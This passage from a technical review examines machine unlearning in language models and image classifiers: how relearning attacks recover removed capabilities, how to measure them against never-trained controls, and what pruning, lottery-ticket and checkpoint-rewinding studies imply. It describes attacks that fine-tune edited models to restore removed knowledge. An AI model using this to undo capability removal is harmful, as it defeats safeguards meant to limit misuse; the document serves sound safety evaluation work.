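Roland and colleagues ask how much ordinary training would give the loss that a model has now. Their baseline is a model of the same size trained on all the data. While it trains, they measure its loss on each domain about 100 times and fit a learning curve $L_i(s)$, which gives the loss on domain $i$ after $s$ training steps. The inverse curve $L_i^{-1}(\ell)$ starts from a loss and gives the step at which the baseline reached it. The compute ratio of a model $M$ is

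$$\mathrm{CR}(M, D_i) = \frac{L_i^{-1}(\ell(M, D_i))}{L_i^{-1}(\ell(M_{\mathrm{BL}}, D_i))},$$

where $\ell(M, D_i)$ is the model's loss on the domain and $M_{\mathrm{BL}}$ is the finished baseline. A ratio of 0.4 means that the model is as good at the domain as the baseline was after 40% of its training.

The fitted curve is a power law, $L(s) = A(s+s_0)^{-\alpha}$, so its inverse is $(A/\ell)^{1/\alpha} - s_0$. If $s_0$ is negligible, the compute ratio is the baseline's loss divided by the model's loss, raised to the power $1/\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the baseline's loss is 3.0, a model with a loss of 3.3 has a ratio of $(3.0/3.3)^{10} = 0.39$, so a 10% higher loss corresponds to 61% less training. At a loss of 4.5, the ratio is 0.02.

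To test relearning, Roland and colleagues compute the ratio again after the attack. This second ratio measures the level the model reaches on a fixed budget, unlike the relearning cost, which is the budget needed to reach a fixed level. Even a model that never had the capability can score well above zero. In an experiment with children's stories, models trained without a given topic averaged 0.78 on that topic before the attack and 0.87 after it, because other stories had taught them most of what they needed.

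Shilov and colleagues convert losses to compute with a curve fitted to four finished models of different sizes. The smallest used about 2% of the compute of the largest, so any ratio below that is an extrapolation.

### Accuracy on withheld facts

If the capability consists of separate facts, the tester can let the attacker retrain the model on some of them and then ask it about the others. *Erase or Hide?* fine-tunes on 10% or 30% of the forget set and tests on the rest. As with Hinton and Plaut's random pairings, if accuracy on the withheld facts rises by more than practice with the question format can explain, the information must still have been in the weights. This reasoning fails for a skill such as Korean, because training on any Korean text helps a model with the rest of the language.

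In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), an attack that used part of the forget set recovered little beyond the facts supplied. This suggests that the other facts are gone, or at least that this attack can't recover them.

The rise in accuracy can be misleading when models start from different levels, as *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) points out. If one model goes from 30% to 60% and another from 50% to 65%, the second rises less but ends with higher accuracy. The paper therefore compares models with nearly the same accuracy before the attack and measures their accuracy on withheld facts afterwards.

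### Why a test needs a never-trained control

A capability may return quickly just because it is easy to learn. Glarou and Jaggi's filter removed 99% of the medical documents before pretraining. Their largest filtered model, with about a billion parameters, still reached the PubMed target after 100,000 tokens, which is between two and three updates. A tester who didn't know about the filtering could easily have mistaken ordinary learning for the return of hidden knowledge.

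The tester therefore runs the same attack on a never-trained control and tunes the learning rate for each model. If the tested model improves faster than the control, something useful survived the removal. In the experiment with invented facts, the combined attack raised the control's score only from 0.06 to 0.08, while the model unlearned with RMU reached 0.76. One pass through the data was not enough to teach the facts from scratch, so most of that recovery must have come from information left in the model.

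A single control model may relearn unusually fast or slowly. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten control image classifiers without one class of image, then fine-tuned them on five images of that class. Seven of the ten reached 90% accuracy on the class, after 44 to 48 passes. Models from one unlearning method took 25 to 35 passes, and successful runs of another took 15 or 16. Both ranges are below the controls' range, so chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the faster relearning.

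Some unlearned models recover more slowly than the control. *UNO* (2025) tested image generators with 20 examples and 50 updates. Every unlearned model recovered less than the control on handwritten digits, but more on faces. The removal may have damaged the model or left it in a state from which the capability is hard to learn, so a slower recovery does not show that the model contains less knowledge of the capability than one that never learned it.

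Training a control for a large existing model would take as much compute as pretraining. A tester can instead fine-tune the model on invented facts and then remove them, so that the control needs only another fine-tuning run, or repeat the removal on a small model. Both options test the removal method, but the result may not carry over to the capability that the large model learned in pretraining.

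### An invented example

Suppose someone removes Korean from a model, and a tester then fine-tunes the original model, the edited one and a never-trained control on Korean text. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Korean tokens (millions) | Loss of original | Loss after removal | Loss of never-trained control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
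| 4 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 32 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The choice of target loss changes the conclusion. With a target of 3.8, the edited model needs 2 million tokens and the control, which never learned Korean, needs 1 million, so the removal looks more than complete. With a target of 2.6, the edited model needs 2 million tokens and the control needs 8 million, so the edited model has clearly kept some of its Korean. With a target of 2.0, the original model's loss, both need 32 million, so the removal looks complete. Neither reaches 1.8, the original model's loss after the same fine-tuning.

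The edited model did keep something, since it reached a loss of 2.6 in a quarter of the time, even though it finished slowly. If the test is meant to limit misuse, the best target is the loss at which the capability becomes useful to an attacker. The tester should choose the target before the attack and publish the whole curve, because the choice of target can reverse the result.

### High losses that disappear at once

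In the example, the edited model starts with a higher loss on Korean than a model never trained on the language. This usually means that the removal has pushed down the probabilities of certain tokens. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. If a removal lowered the logit of every Korean token by 20, the loss on Korean would rise sharply, but the model would still score the best-fitting Korean word above the other Korean words. Adding 20 back to each of those logits would restore the capability completely.

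Shilov and colleagues correct for this with logit calibration. Before measuring the loss, they train a bias for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and add it to that token's logit. The training minimizes the forget loss plus 100 times the retain loss, so it can't lower the forget loss by raising the retain loss much. Because the biases are the same in every context, they can correct the model's estimate of how common each token is but can't teach it which word follows which. Shilov and colleagues calibrate every model in the comparison, including those trained on filtered text.

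Calibration doesn't undo suppression that depends on the context, but a few training updates may. Glarou and Jaggi trained two versions of a small model that differed only in whether ordinary training and suppression shared the optimizer's stored averages. Loss on medical text was 11.0 higher than an unfiltered model's with sharing and 0.5 higher without it. Yet the two versions needed nearly the same amount of training to relearn the material, 1.62 and 1.66 times as much as a filtered model. The starting loss is therefore a poor predictor of how long recovery will take.

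### Damaged models

A badly damaged model learns everything slowly, including the removed capability. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that some unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama recovered little under attack because their general behaviour had collapsed. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues produced an extreme case by zeroing the largest 3% of the MLP weights in a small model. The model's score on the forgotten answers was 0.03 both before and after fine-tuning on the retain set, but this is not evidence of robustness because its score for general usefulness had fallen to zero. A model can also show no recovery because it never lost the capability. When the same researchers added random noise to the MLP weights of a larger model, its accuracy on questions about cyberattacks fell only from 58% to 56%, and the attack did not raise it.

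Damage to a network can also make recovery look fast. In an experiment by Yong and colleagues, models unlearned with a method called SCRUB reached 90% accuracy on the forgotten class after only four or five passes, but by then their accuracy on every other class was 0%. The models may have been assigning every image to the forgotten class.

The tester should measure retained performance before and after the attack, because general damage can also slow relearning. Shilov and colleagues also compared their model with less thoroughly trained filtered models that had about the same loss on general knowledge. Their model took about as long to relearn biology as one of these, so general weakness probably doesn't explain its resistance. A simpler check is to fine-tune the edited model and the original on something new to both, such as a language. If the edited model learns that more slowly too,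 part of its apparent resistance comes from damage.

### Masks and averages

If a mask like the one in the pruning code of Cai and colleagues stays on during the attack, the test measures only what the rest of the network can relearn. The tester can avoid this by loading the stored weights into a copy of the model that has no masking code.

After a capability is removed, a few tokens can account for most of the rise in average loss. If the loss on one token in 100 rises from 2 to 102 and the rest stay at 2, the average rises to 3, although the model predicts nearly all of the text as well as before. To rule this out, Shilov and colleagues plotted the loss of every token in their biology text. They found a broad shift towards higher losses, with no long tail of extreme values.

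Some unevenness in the losses is normal, because most words in a specialist text are ordinary ones. In a few example sentences from Roland and colleagues, a model trained without a domain had higher losses mainly on technical words such as "fission" and "latency". The control that was never trained on the domain shows how uneven the losses should be.

### Comparing zeroing and deletion in one model

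The same methods could test the predictions about zeroed and deleted neurons. The experimenter would take one trained transformer with smooth activations and no biases, choose the neurons that support a capability, and apply each treatment to those neurons in a separate copy of the model. The experimenter would then train every copy on the same text in the same order, using several learning rates and random seeds. In the table, recovery "elsewhere" means recovery through neurons and heads that the experimenter did not alter.

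| Treatment | Prediction for the removed neurons | Predicted relearning cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mask removed | The old values work again at once | None |
| Mask kept | No useful change | That of recovery elsewhere |
| Outgoing weights zeroed | Outgoing weights grow from the first update, and the old incoming weights help | Lowest of the edited models that need training |
| Incoming and outgoing weights zeroed | Stay at zero | Same as with the mask kept |
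| Reset to small random values | Grow, but have to relearn what they detect | Between one-sided zeroing and deletion, probably closer to deletion |
| Deleted | None left to change | Same as with the mask kept |
| Deleted, then fresh neurons added | New outgoing weights grow from the first update | About the same as after a reset |
| Never-trained control | Learn normally, with no earlier knowledge of the capability | That of learning for the first time |

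The firmest prediction is that keeping the mask, zeroing the neurons' incoming and outgoing weights, and deleting the neurons will all give the same loss curve, apart from rounding errors, because the surviving weights start with the same values and receive the same gradients. This holds for plain gradient descent and for Adam, which treats each weight separately. If the curves differ, the experimenter should check for a forgotten bias, a leftover optimizer average or an adapter. A second run could add a little noise to the zeros before fine-tuning, which should move the fully zeroed model onto roughly the same curve as the reset one.

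The formulas don't predict the size of the other gaps. The gap between one-sided zeroing and resetting would measure how much the surviving half of each neuron helps an attacker. The gap between deletion and the never-trained control would measure how much of the capability remains in the rest of the network, and for a broad capability this may well be the largest gap. If so, the choice between zeroing and deletion would matter much less than the choice of what to remove.

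No published experiment seems to compare these treatments on a removed capability, although one could exist under another name. He and colleagues and Cai and colleagues came closest with their work on soft and hard filter pruning, but they removed the least important filters and measured final accuracy rather than the time to recover a lost ability. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) prunes the neurons that support a concept and retrains the model until its performance returns, but it tracks where the concept reappears and does not compare ways of removing the neurons.

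## What the surviving weights and the pruning pattern still hold

A deleted neuron cannot regrow, so if a capability returns quickly after deletion, the remaining parameters must have helped. Pruning researchers have studied these parameters, mostly to find out whether they could train a small network as well as a large one. Their experiments separate two things that a pruned network keeps, the values of the surviving weights and the pattern of zeros, and measure how much each helps when training starts again. None of these experiments removes a single capability and times its return, though. They remove the smallest weights rather than the ones that support a particular capability, and they measure accuracy on a whole task, such as naming the objects in photographs.

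### The lottery-ticket procedure

A pruned network often works as well as the full one, but a network with the same few connections usually learns badly from new random weights. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found a way around this with a four-step procedure:

1. Start a network from random weights $\theta_0$ and train it.
2. Set the smallest weights to zero and record the positions in a mask $m$, with a 0 for each pruned weight and a 1 for each survivor.
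3. Return the survivors to earlier values, which is weight rewinding. Frankle and Carbin went all the way back to $\theta_0$, while later versions go back to the values after $K$ training steps.
4. Train the survivors again, with the pruned weights held at zero.

The procedure works best in rounds. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, seven rounds leave 21% of them ($0.8^7$).

Suppose the full network reaches its lowest loss on held-out data after $j$ steps, with accuracy $a$. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that some mask $m$ exists for which the sparse network, starting from $m \odot \theta_0$, reaches its own lowest loss after $j'$ steps with accuracy $a'$, such that

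$$j' \le j, \qquad a' \ge a, \qquad \|m\|_0 \ll |\theta|.$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes multiplying each weight by its mask value, and the last condition means that only a small fraction of the weights survive. The mask and the initial values together form a winning ticket.

In a network of 266,000 weights trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest loss 38% sooner than the full network. With the same mask but new random weights, the network took 2.5 times as long as the ticket to reach its lowest loss and was half a percentage point less accurate, so the mask alone does not explain the ticket's success.

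In larger networks, rewinding to the random starting weights ($K = 0$) fails. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), a ticket for the image classifier ResNet-50 rewound this way reached 73.7% on ImageNet, 2.4 points below the full network and barely above the 73.4% that the same mask reached with new random weights. Rewinding to a slightly later step fixes this. Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, therefore define the hypothesis for some step $K$. Under this definition, a network that starts from $m \odot \theta_K$ trains to the accuracy of the pruned network, while one that starts from new random weights under the same mask typically does not. If $K$ is above zero, the ticket's weights have already learned something from the data.

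### Weights that were already moving toward zero

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) tested whether it matters that pruned weights stay at zero by freezing them at their initial random values instead. The networks did clearly worse, except at very heavy pruning. Their explanation is that the weights that are smallest at the end of training are mostly ones that training was already moving toward zero, so setting them to zero moves them further in the same direction.

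To check this, they set each pruned weight to zero if it had shrunk during training and froze it at its initial value if it had grown. This worked as well as the usual procedure when few weights were pruned and better when many were. Applying the same rule to the starting values of the surviving weights improved the results further.

If pruning works like training, a mask should improve even a network whose weights have never been trained. Zhou and colleagues applied masks from trained networks to the random starting weights and measured accuracy without training them. On MNIST, where guessing gives 10%, an ordinary pruning mask gave nearly 40%. A mask that also removed weights whose sign had changed during training gave 80%. They then replaced every surviving weight with a constant of the same sign, and accuracy reached 86% on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten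 classes.

Training was probably not shrinking the weights behind a capability, so these results are not evidence that weights zeroed to remove a capability would stay at zero.

Lottery tickets reset to new random values trained better if each surviving weight kept its original sign, and this worked even when the weights were all set to the same size. If this holds for a removed capability, a reset has to randomize the signs as well as the sizes. Dividing a neuron's weights by 1,000 makes them nearly zero but keeps their signs and relative sizes, so it is a much weaker removal than a random reset.

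### Why tickets train well

Evci and colleagues found that tickets differed from other sparse networks in being closer to the pruned network, meaning the trained network after pruning and before rewinding. The tickets' initial gradients were weak, which counts against the idea that they train well because they start with stronger gradients.

The experiments used LeNet5, a small digit classifier, with 95% of its weights pruned, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 80% pruned. LeNet5 was rewound to its random starting weights and ResNet-50 to step 2,000, about the sixth pass through the data. The random starts in this table use the same masks as the tickets.

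| | LeNet5 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the pruned network | 98.53% | 75.60% |
| Accuracy of the ticket | 98.52% | 75.73% |
| Accuracy from a random start | 97.04% | 71.16% |
| Ticket's answers that differ from the pruned network's | 0.9% | 9.4% |
| Random start's answers that differ from the pruned network's | 2.8% | 20.3% |

Higher accuracy alone can't explain why the tickets' predictions matched the pruned network's so often. ResNet-50 networks that Evci and colleagues trained and pruned separately were about as accurate as the tickets, but their predictions differed from the pruned network's on 16% of the images.

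They also mixed the weights of two networks in varying proportions and measured the loss of each mixture. If no mixture is much worse than the two original networks, the two lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. The trained tickets were in the same basin as the pruned network, but the networks trained from random starts were not. Training a ticket therefore mostly recovers the pruned network's solution.

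Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, agree that tickets return to the same region, though not necessarily to the same basin. They conclude that finding these tickets requires training the full network first. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, found that tickets also share a basin with the unpruned network. They first had to correct for the fact that mixing weights makes the activations vary too little.

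In *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied what the mask contributes. A mask confines training to the surviving weights, so it selects a slice of the space of all possible weights. At high sparsity, a round of pruning kept full accuracy when a path of low error still connected the new solution to the previous one. They interpret this to mean that a good mask selects a slice that still passes through the low-error region around the earlier solution.

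Training returns to this region only from a late enough rewind point. On CIFAR-10, step 250 was too early but step 2,000 was late enough. On ImageNet, training returned from step 5,000 but not from step 1,250. From the later points, it returned even after Paul and colleagues added random changes as large as those made by a round of pruning.

These experiments retrained the networks on the full original dataset, so they don't show what happens when the forget data is missing. An attacker, however, supplies that data. A network that has lost many of its weights, and had the rest reset to their values from early in training, can evidently still return to nearly the same solution when retrained on the right examples.

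### When the surviving values matter less

*Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018) seems to contradict this. Liu, Sun and colleagues pruned image classifiers with several methods, then either fine-tuned the surviving weights or trained the same pruned architecture from new random weights. When the pruning removed whole filters or blocks, the networks trained from random weights were about as accurate as the fine-tuned ones, or more accurate, in nearly every case. When it removed single weights, they mostly matched the fine-tuned ones on small datasets but not on ImageNet. The table gives some of the accuracies.

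| Pruning | Network, data and learning rate | Weights from the original training | New random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole filters | ResNet-34, ImageNet | 72.6% (fine-tuned) | 72.8%, or 73.0% with longer training |
| 60% of single weights | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1% (fine-tuned) | 73.7%, or 74.9% with longer training |
| 80% of single weights | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 91.8% (ticket) | 91.7% |
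| 80% of single weights | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 90.9% (ticket) | 89.7% |

The tickets in the table start from the original random weights. They had an advantage only at the lower learning rate, where both kinds of network did worse than at the higher one. When whole filters were removed, tickets had no advantage at either rate. A high learning rate probably moves the weights so far that their exact starting point matters little.

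The two sets of results are compatible. The surviving weights' values improve final accuracy when pruning removes many single weights and the dataset is large, provided that the surviving weights have had at least some training. The values add little when pruning removes whole filters, because the result is an ordinary, narrower network, which learns well from random weights.

Deleting whole neurons still leaves weights that can speed up retraining, even when they add nothing to the final accuracy. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the surviving weights for 20 passes through the data and trained the random networks for at least 90. The surviving weights therefore saved more than three quarters of the retraining. This saving matters more to an attacker with a small budget than the accuracy after a full training run.

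An experimenter could measure this saving for a single capability by comparing the pruned network with a never-trained control. They would have to delete the same number of neurons from the control so that both networks are the same size.

### How much a mask can record

A mask also holds information about the data, because the training data helped to determine which weights ended up small. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, count this information as part of the size of a network. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, their effective parameter count is

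$$p_{\text{eff}} = \|m\|_0 + I(m; D),$$

where the first term is the number of surviving weights and $I(m; D)$ is the mutual information between the mask and the training data $D$, meaning how much someone learns about one from seeing the other. They prove that this sum can replace the ordinary parameter count in a theorem about how large a network has to be to fit noisy data smoothly. Two equally sparse networks can therefore differ in effective size, if one mask came from training and the other was random. They suggest that this is why nobody has found a quick way to pick good tickets before training.

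The number of possible masks limits how much information a pruning pattern can hold. Specifying which 60% of a million weights to prune takes about 970,000 bits, or nearly one bit per weight. The amount of information about the data must be smaller, since the random starting weights also influence which weights end up small. Specifying 300 neurons out of 100,000 takes only about 2,900 bits, or less than 400 bytes. This is far too little to store a language, but it could show an attacker which part of the network to work on. Zeroed rows show which neurons are missing. Excision hides most of this information, because the smaller matrix shows only how many neurons were removed.

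Xiao and colleagues tried to show that a pruning mask records particular training data. They used the lottery-ticket method to prune 60% of the weights of the image classifier ResNet-18, once with all the training data and once without 5% of it. Only about 58% of the pruned positions were the same in both masks. They conclude that the mask depends on the omitted data, and that a developer who has to make a model forget data should therefore change the mask too.

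The 58% overlap does not establish this, because two unrelated random masks that each prune 60% of the weights would share 60% of their pruned positions. (If the 58% is a share of the positions pruned in either mask, the chance level is 43%.) Two training runs can also end with different masks only because they saw the data in a different order. A comparison with two runs on the same data is missing. If their masks also overlapped by 58%, leaving out the 5% would have had no visible effect on the overlap.

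In a second test, Xiao and colleagues reconstructed training images from a ResNet-18 with 40% of its weights pruned. The distance between reconstructed and real images was 5,295 for the original sparse model, 5,786 after their un-pruning method had removed the influence of 20% of the data, and 5,841 after it had removed the influence of 40%. The worse reconstructions are consistent with the model having lost information. But un-pruning changes the surviving weights as well as the mask, so we can't tell from this test how much of the information was in the mask.

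A mask is also of little use without the weights it came from. Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the network's output, and each training run orders them differently, so a mask from one run removes the wrong connections in another. Adnan and colleagues matched the neurons of two trained networks by their activations and rearranged the mask to fit. The rearranged mask worked better on the second network's early weights than the original did, but they had to train the second network in full to find the match. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) likewise concludes from a toy model that a ticket consists of a mask and its initial values, not just a mask. The surviving weights are therefore probably much more useful than the pattern of zeros to someone who downloads an edited model.

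### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Pruning researchers rewind weights to help a network recover its accuracy, but a developer could also use rewinding to remove a capability. The developer would load a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before the model learned the capability, then repeat the later training on only the retained data. If the checkpoint predates all of the forget data, the resulting model has never been trained on that data. But most capabilities don't begin at a particular point in training. For example, Korean text is normally spread throughout pretraining, so the only checkpoint without any Korean is the random initialization.

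An early checkpoint that has seen some of the forget data may still be bad at the task, but it is less safe than that suggests. The ResNet-50 tickets show that weights from the sixth pass through the data can already lead training back to a particular solution. The same concern applies to rewinding only the neurons that support a capability.

A pruned network can recover well without rewinding its weights. Renda, Frankle and Carbin (*Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, 2020) tested three ways to retrain a pruned network. Fine-tuning starts from the final weights and uses the last, small learning rate. Weight rewinding restores both the weights and the learning rate from an earlier point in training. Learning-rate rewinding keeps the final weights but repeats the earlier, higher learning rates. Both kinds of rewinding beat fine-tuning on image classifiers and a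 translation model, and learning-rate rewinding did at least as well as weight rewinding. With learning-rate rewinding, they cut ResNet-50 to about a sixth of its weights without losing accuracy. A relearning attack on a pruned model should therefore include high learning rates.

*Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) turned rewinding into an unlearning method with a mathematical guarantee. To remove some examples, the method loads the checkpoint from $K$ steps before the end of the original training, trains for $K$ steps on the remaining data and adds random noise to every weight. If nobody saved that checkpoint, the method can recover it by solving the training updates backwards, provided the training used plain gradient descent.

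The checkpoint has already seen the examples to remove, so the guarantee depends on the noise. It requires that for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$P(\text{unlearned} \in S) \le e^{\epsilon}\, P(\text{retrained} \in S) + \delta,$$

and the same with the two models exchanged, where the retrained model comes from the same procedure without the removed examples. If $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, this is exact unlearning. The noise that the proof requires is proportional to the share of examples removed and to

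$$h(K) = \left(\left(1 + \frac{\eta L n}{n-m}\right)^{T-K} - 1\right)(1 + \eta L)^K.$$

In this formula, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change, $n$ is the number of examples and $m$ is the number to remove. When $K = T$, the method starts over and needs no noise.

Partial rewinding does surprisingly little to reduce the noise that the guarantee requires. Suppose training took 1,000 steps, $\eta L$ is 0.01 and the developer wants to remove 1% of the examples. Compared with not rewinding at all, going back 500 steps reduces the required noise by only 5%, going back 900 steps by 42%, and going back 990 steps by 91%. These numbers come from a worst-case bound, so the real influence of the removed examples may fade much sooner. But a developer who needs the guarantee has to repeat nearly all of the training or accept a lot of noise.

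Mu and Klabjan tested the method on a ResNet-18 that classified photographs of 100 celebrities as male or female. They removed all the photographs of a few people and added a fixed amount of noise. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model's score on the removed photographs fell from 0.999 to 0.900 after they rewound about three quarters of the training. A model retrained without those photographs scored 0.946. The noise probably explains why the rewound model scored lower, since its score on new photographs also fell, from 0.984 to 0.953, while full retraining left that score unchanged.

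They also used membership inference attacks, which predict whether a given photograph was in the training data. On the same scale, an attack on the model's outputs scored 0.60 after simple fine-tuning on the remaining data, 0.53 after rewinding three quarters of the training and 0.50 after full retraining. This suggests that rewinding removed most of what the attack could detect, but Xiao and colleagues found that slightly changing the mix of examples could move some such scores anywhere between 0 and 1. The tests did not include relearning, so they can't show how quickly the model would relearn the removed photographs.

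Rewinding is most practical for a capability that a model learned late, such as during fine-tuning, because the developer can return to the checkpoint from before that stage and repeat only the later training. A developer who expects to remove a capability could also hold back its data until the end of pretraining and save a checkpoint just before adding it. This only works if the developer can identify the data in advance, because any examples that slip into earlier training will also affect the checkpoint.

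## Cutting neurons out of a model that is already trained

Rewinding requires a checkpoint from before the model learned the capability. A developer who has only the finished model can look for the neurons that support the capability and zero or delete them. The search takes little computing, and a neuron whose weights are all zero usually stays dead in later training because its gradients are also zero. Whether the capability comes back therefore depends mainly on how much of it lies outside the neurons the developer found.

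### Finding the parts to remove

The simplest way to choose which neurons to cut is to compare their activations. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez average each neuron's activation over words with a certain label, such as place names, and over all other words. They then rank the neurons by the difference between the two averages, largest first.

This ranking ignores how much the model needs a neuron for other things. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, therefore score each neuron $n$ by a ratio:

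$$\text{score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}}, n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}}, n) + \epsilon},$$

where $I(D, n)$ is the average size of the neuron's activation on the data $D$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text scores about 6. One that averages 2.0 on code and 1.0 on other text scores only about 2, although it is more than three times as active on code. Pruning by this score starts with the specialists and leaves busy, shared neurons until later.

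Activations show when a neuron responds, but not whether the output depends on it. Gradients give a better estimate of that dependence. Multiplying a weight by the derivative of the loss with respect to it gives roughly the size of the change in loss if the weight were set to zero. For a weight of 0.5 and a derivative of −2, the loss would rise by about 1. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues, 2026) calculates this for an image classifier on both the forget set and the retain set, and subtracts one from the other. *PruneForget* (Tai, Zheng and Yeh, 2026) divides the size of the forget-set gradient by the size of the retain-set gradient. Such estimates are accurate only for small changes, so they are unreliable when many neurons are removed at once.

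In *Forget-It-All*, Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026) score individual weights in the image generator Stable Diffusion. They run the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a concept, such as "a golf ball on a table" and "a table". They then select the weights that consistently carry a stronger signal when the prompt mentions the golf ball.

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) argue in *SCALPEL* that neurons and layers are the wrong units to remove, because one neuron can serve several capabilities and one capability can involve many layers. They train a low-rank adapter for each matrix, which limits the change to two independent directions. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, the adapter has 8,192 parameters, while the matrix itself has 4.2 million. Training shrinks the gap between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers and penalizes any effect on ordinary text. As printed,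 the loss keeps falling after the gap reaches zero, so training could teach the model to prefer wrong answers.

### Zeroing half of a small language model

Lo and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, to mark the names of people, places and organisations in news text. This took three passes through the training sentences. They then zeroed the half of its neurons that ranked highest for place names and retrained it on the same task. They repeated the experiment with DistilGPT2, which has 82 million parameters, and also zeroed a random half of that model's neurons for comparison.

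The table gives F1 scores averaged over three runs. An F1 score combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of all names that the model finds.

| Model and neurons zeroed | Before | After zeroing | After 2 passes | After 4 passes | After 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, highest-ranked | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.924 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, highest-ranked | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.472 | 0.507 |
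| DistilGPT2, random | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.402 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT regained nearly all of its score in two passes and improved only slightly after that. Lo and colleagues conclude that models can quickly regain a concept after pruning, which makes permanent removal difficult.

Before pruning, 22% of the neurons in DistilBERT that responded most to place names were in the last layer and 14% were two layers earlier. After retraining, the shares were 9% and 20%, so the concept seemed to have moved to earlier layers. However, saliency is a ranking, so some neurons always rank highest. Pruning had removed the top-ranked neurons, many of them in the last layers, so part of the shift towards other neurons would be expected anyway.

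The DistilGPT2 results are harder to interpret. The last layer's share before pruning should not depend on which neurons Lo and colleagues pruned afterwards, but it differs between their two experiments. The share is listed as 26% before pruning and 8% after retraining in the experiment with the highest-ranked neurons, and as 7% and 28% in the one with random neurons. One of the two tables may have its columns swapped. If it is the table for the highest-ranked neurons, the concept moved to later layers in this model, not earlier ones.

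They also found that place names tended to reappear in neurons that had already responded to related words. Before pruning, one neuron in DistilBERT responded most to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two passes of retraining, its top words included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus". After eight passes, they again included "Bronze", so the neuron apparently now responded to place names as well as the kinds of words it had responded to before.

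Lo and colleagues warn that the exact relationship between a neuron's old role and the concept it relearns is unclear. When they removed person names, the last two layers responded most to the concept after retraining. But the similarity between the old and new roles of the neurons in those layers averaged only 0.11 and 0.04, where 1 means the same meaning. An earlier related role may help a neuron relearn a concept, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

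### Recovery without a control

The recovery took at most two passes through the training data, but the model had learned the whole task in only three. With 14,987 training sentences in batches of eight, two passes are about 3,750 updates, or two thirds of the original fine-tuning. The first measurement came after the second pass, so the recovery could have taken 50 updates or all 3,750.

A control that was never trained on the task would help tell these possibilities apart. The experimenter could take the pretrained DistilBERT before it was trained to mark names, zero the same neurons and train it in the same way. If it also reached about 0.915 after two passes, the result would not be evidence that any memory of the task had survived. The control's pretraining text would also have included place names, so the comparison could not show how much general knowledge of places had survived.

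The removal was also far from selective. About three in ten names in the test data are places, so a model that had lost only those would still have an F1 score of about 0.77. DistilBERT's score was 0.034, which means it had lost the ability to mark names of any kind. This may be because of which neurons were removed. Their numbering suggests that they were among the 768 numbers in the vector that passes from block to block, rather than MLP neurons. Every block uses that vector, so zeroing half of it would damage nearly everything the model does. Lo and colleagues report no random pruning for DistilBERT, so we can't tell whether zeroing a different half would have done the same damage.

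In DistilGPT2, zeroing random neurons did more damage than zeroing the ones selected for place names, so it is doubtful that the task depended on the selected neurons. Lo and colleagues point out that recovery was slower after random pruning, but the randomly pruned model started from a lower score and gained more in the first two passes (0.111 compared with 0.069). The model with the selected neurons zeroed rose well above its original score. The original fine-tuning had therefore probably stopped too early, and some of the apparent recovery was just further training.

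It is also unclear whether the zeroed neurons could become active again, because Lo and colleagues do not say which of a neuron's weights they zeroed or whether they held them at zero during retraining. Their diagrams of the retrained models show pruned neurons as inactive, which suggests that they stayed that way. But their pseudocode compares pruned neurons before and after retraining, which would be pointless if the neurons stayed inactive. If they did become active again, the experiment is weaker evidence about the rest of the network than Lo and colleagues assume in their conclusion.

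### Pruning a skill from larger models

Pochinkov and Schoots pruned programming ability from several families of language models, with general text as the retain set. They removed 2% of the MLP neurons at a time and recalculated the scores after each step. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the largest they tested from Meta's OPT family, they could reduce next-token accuracy on code by about 35% while losing 5% of the accuracy on general text. When they reduced code accuracy by 80%, the loss on general text rose to about 20%.

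They also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. Perplexity rose 64-fold on code and doubled on general text. This means the loss rose by 4.2 on code and 0.7 on general text.

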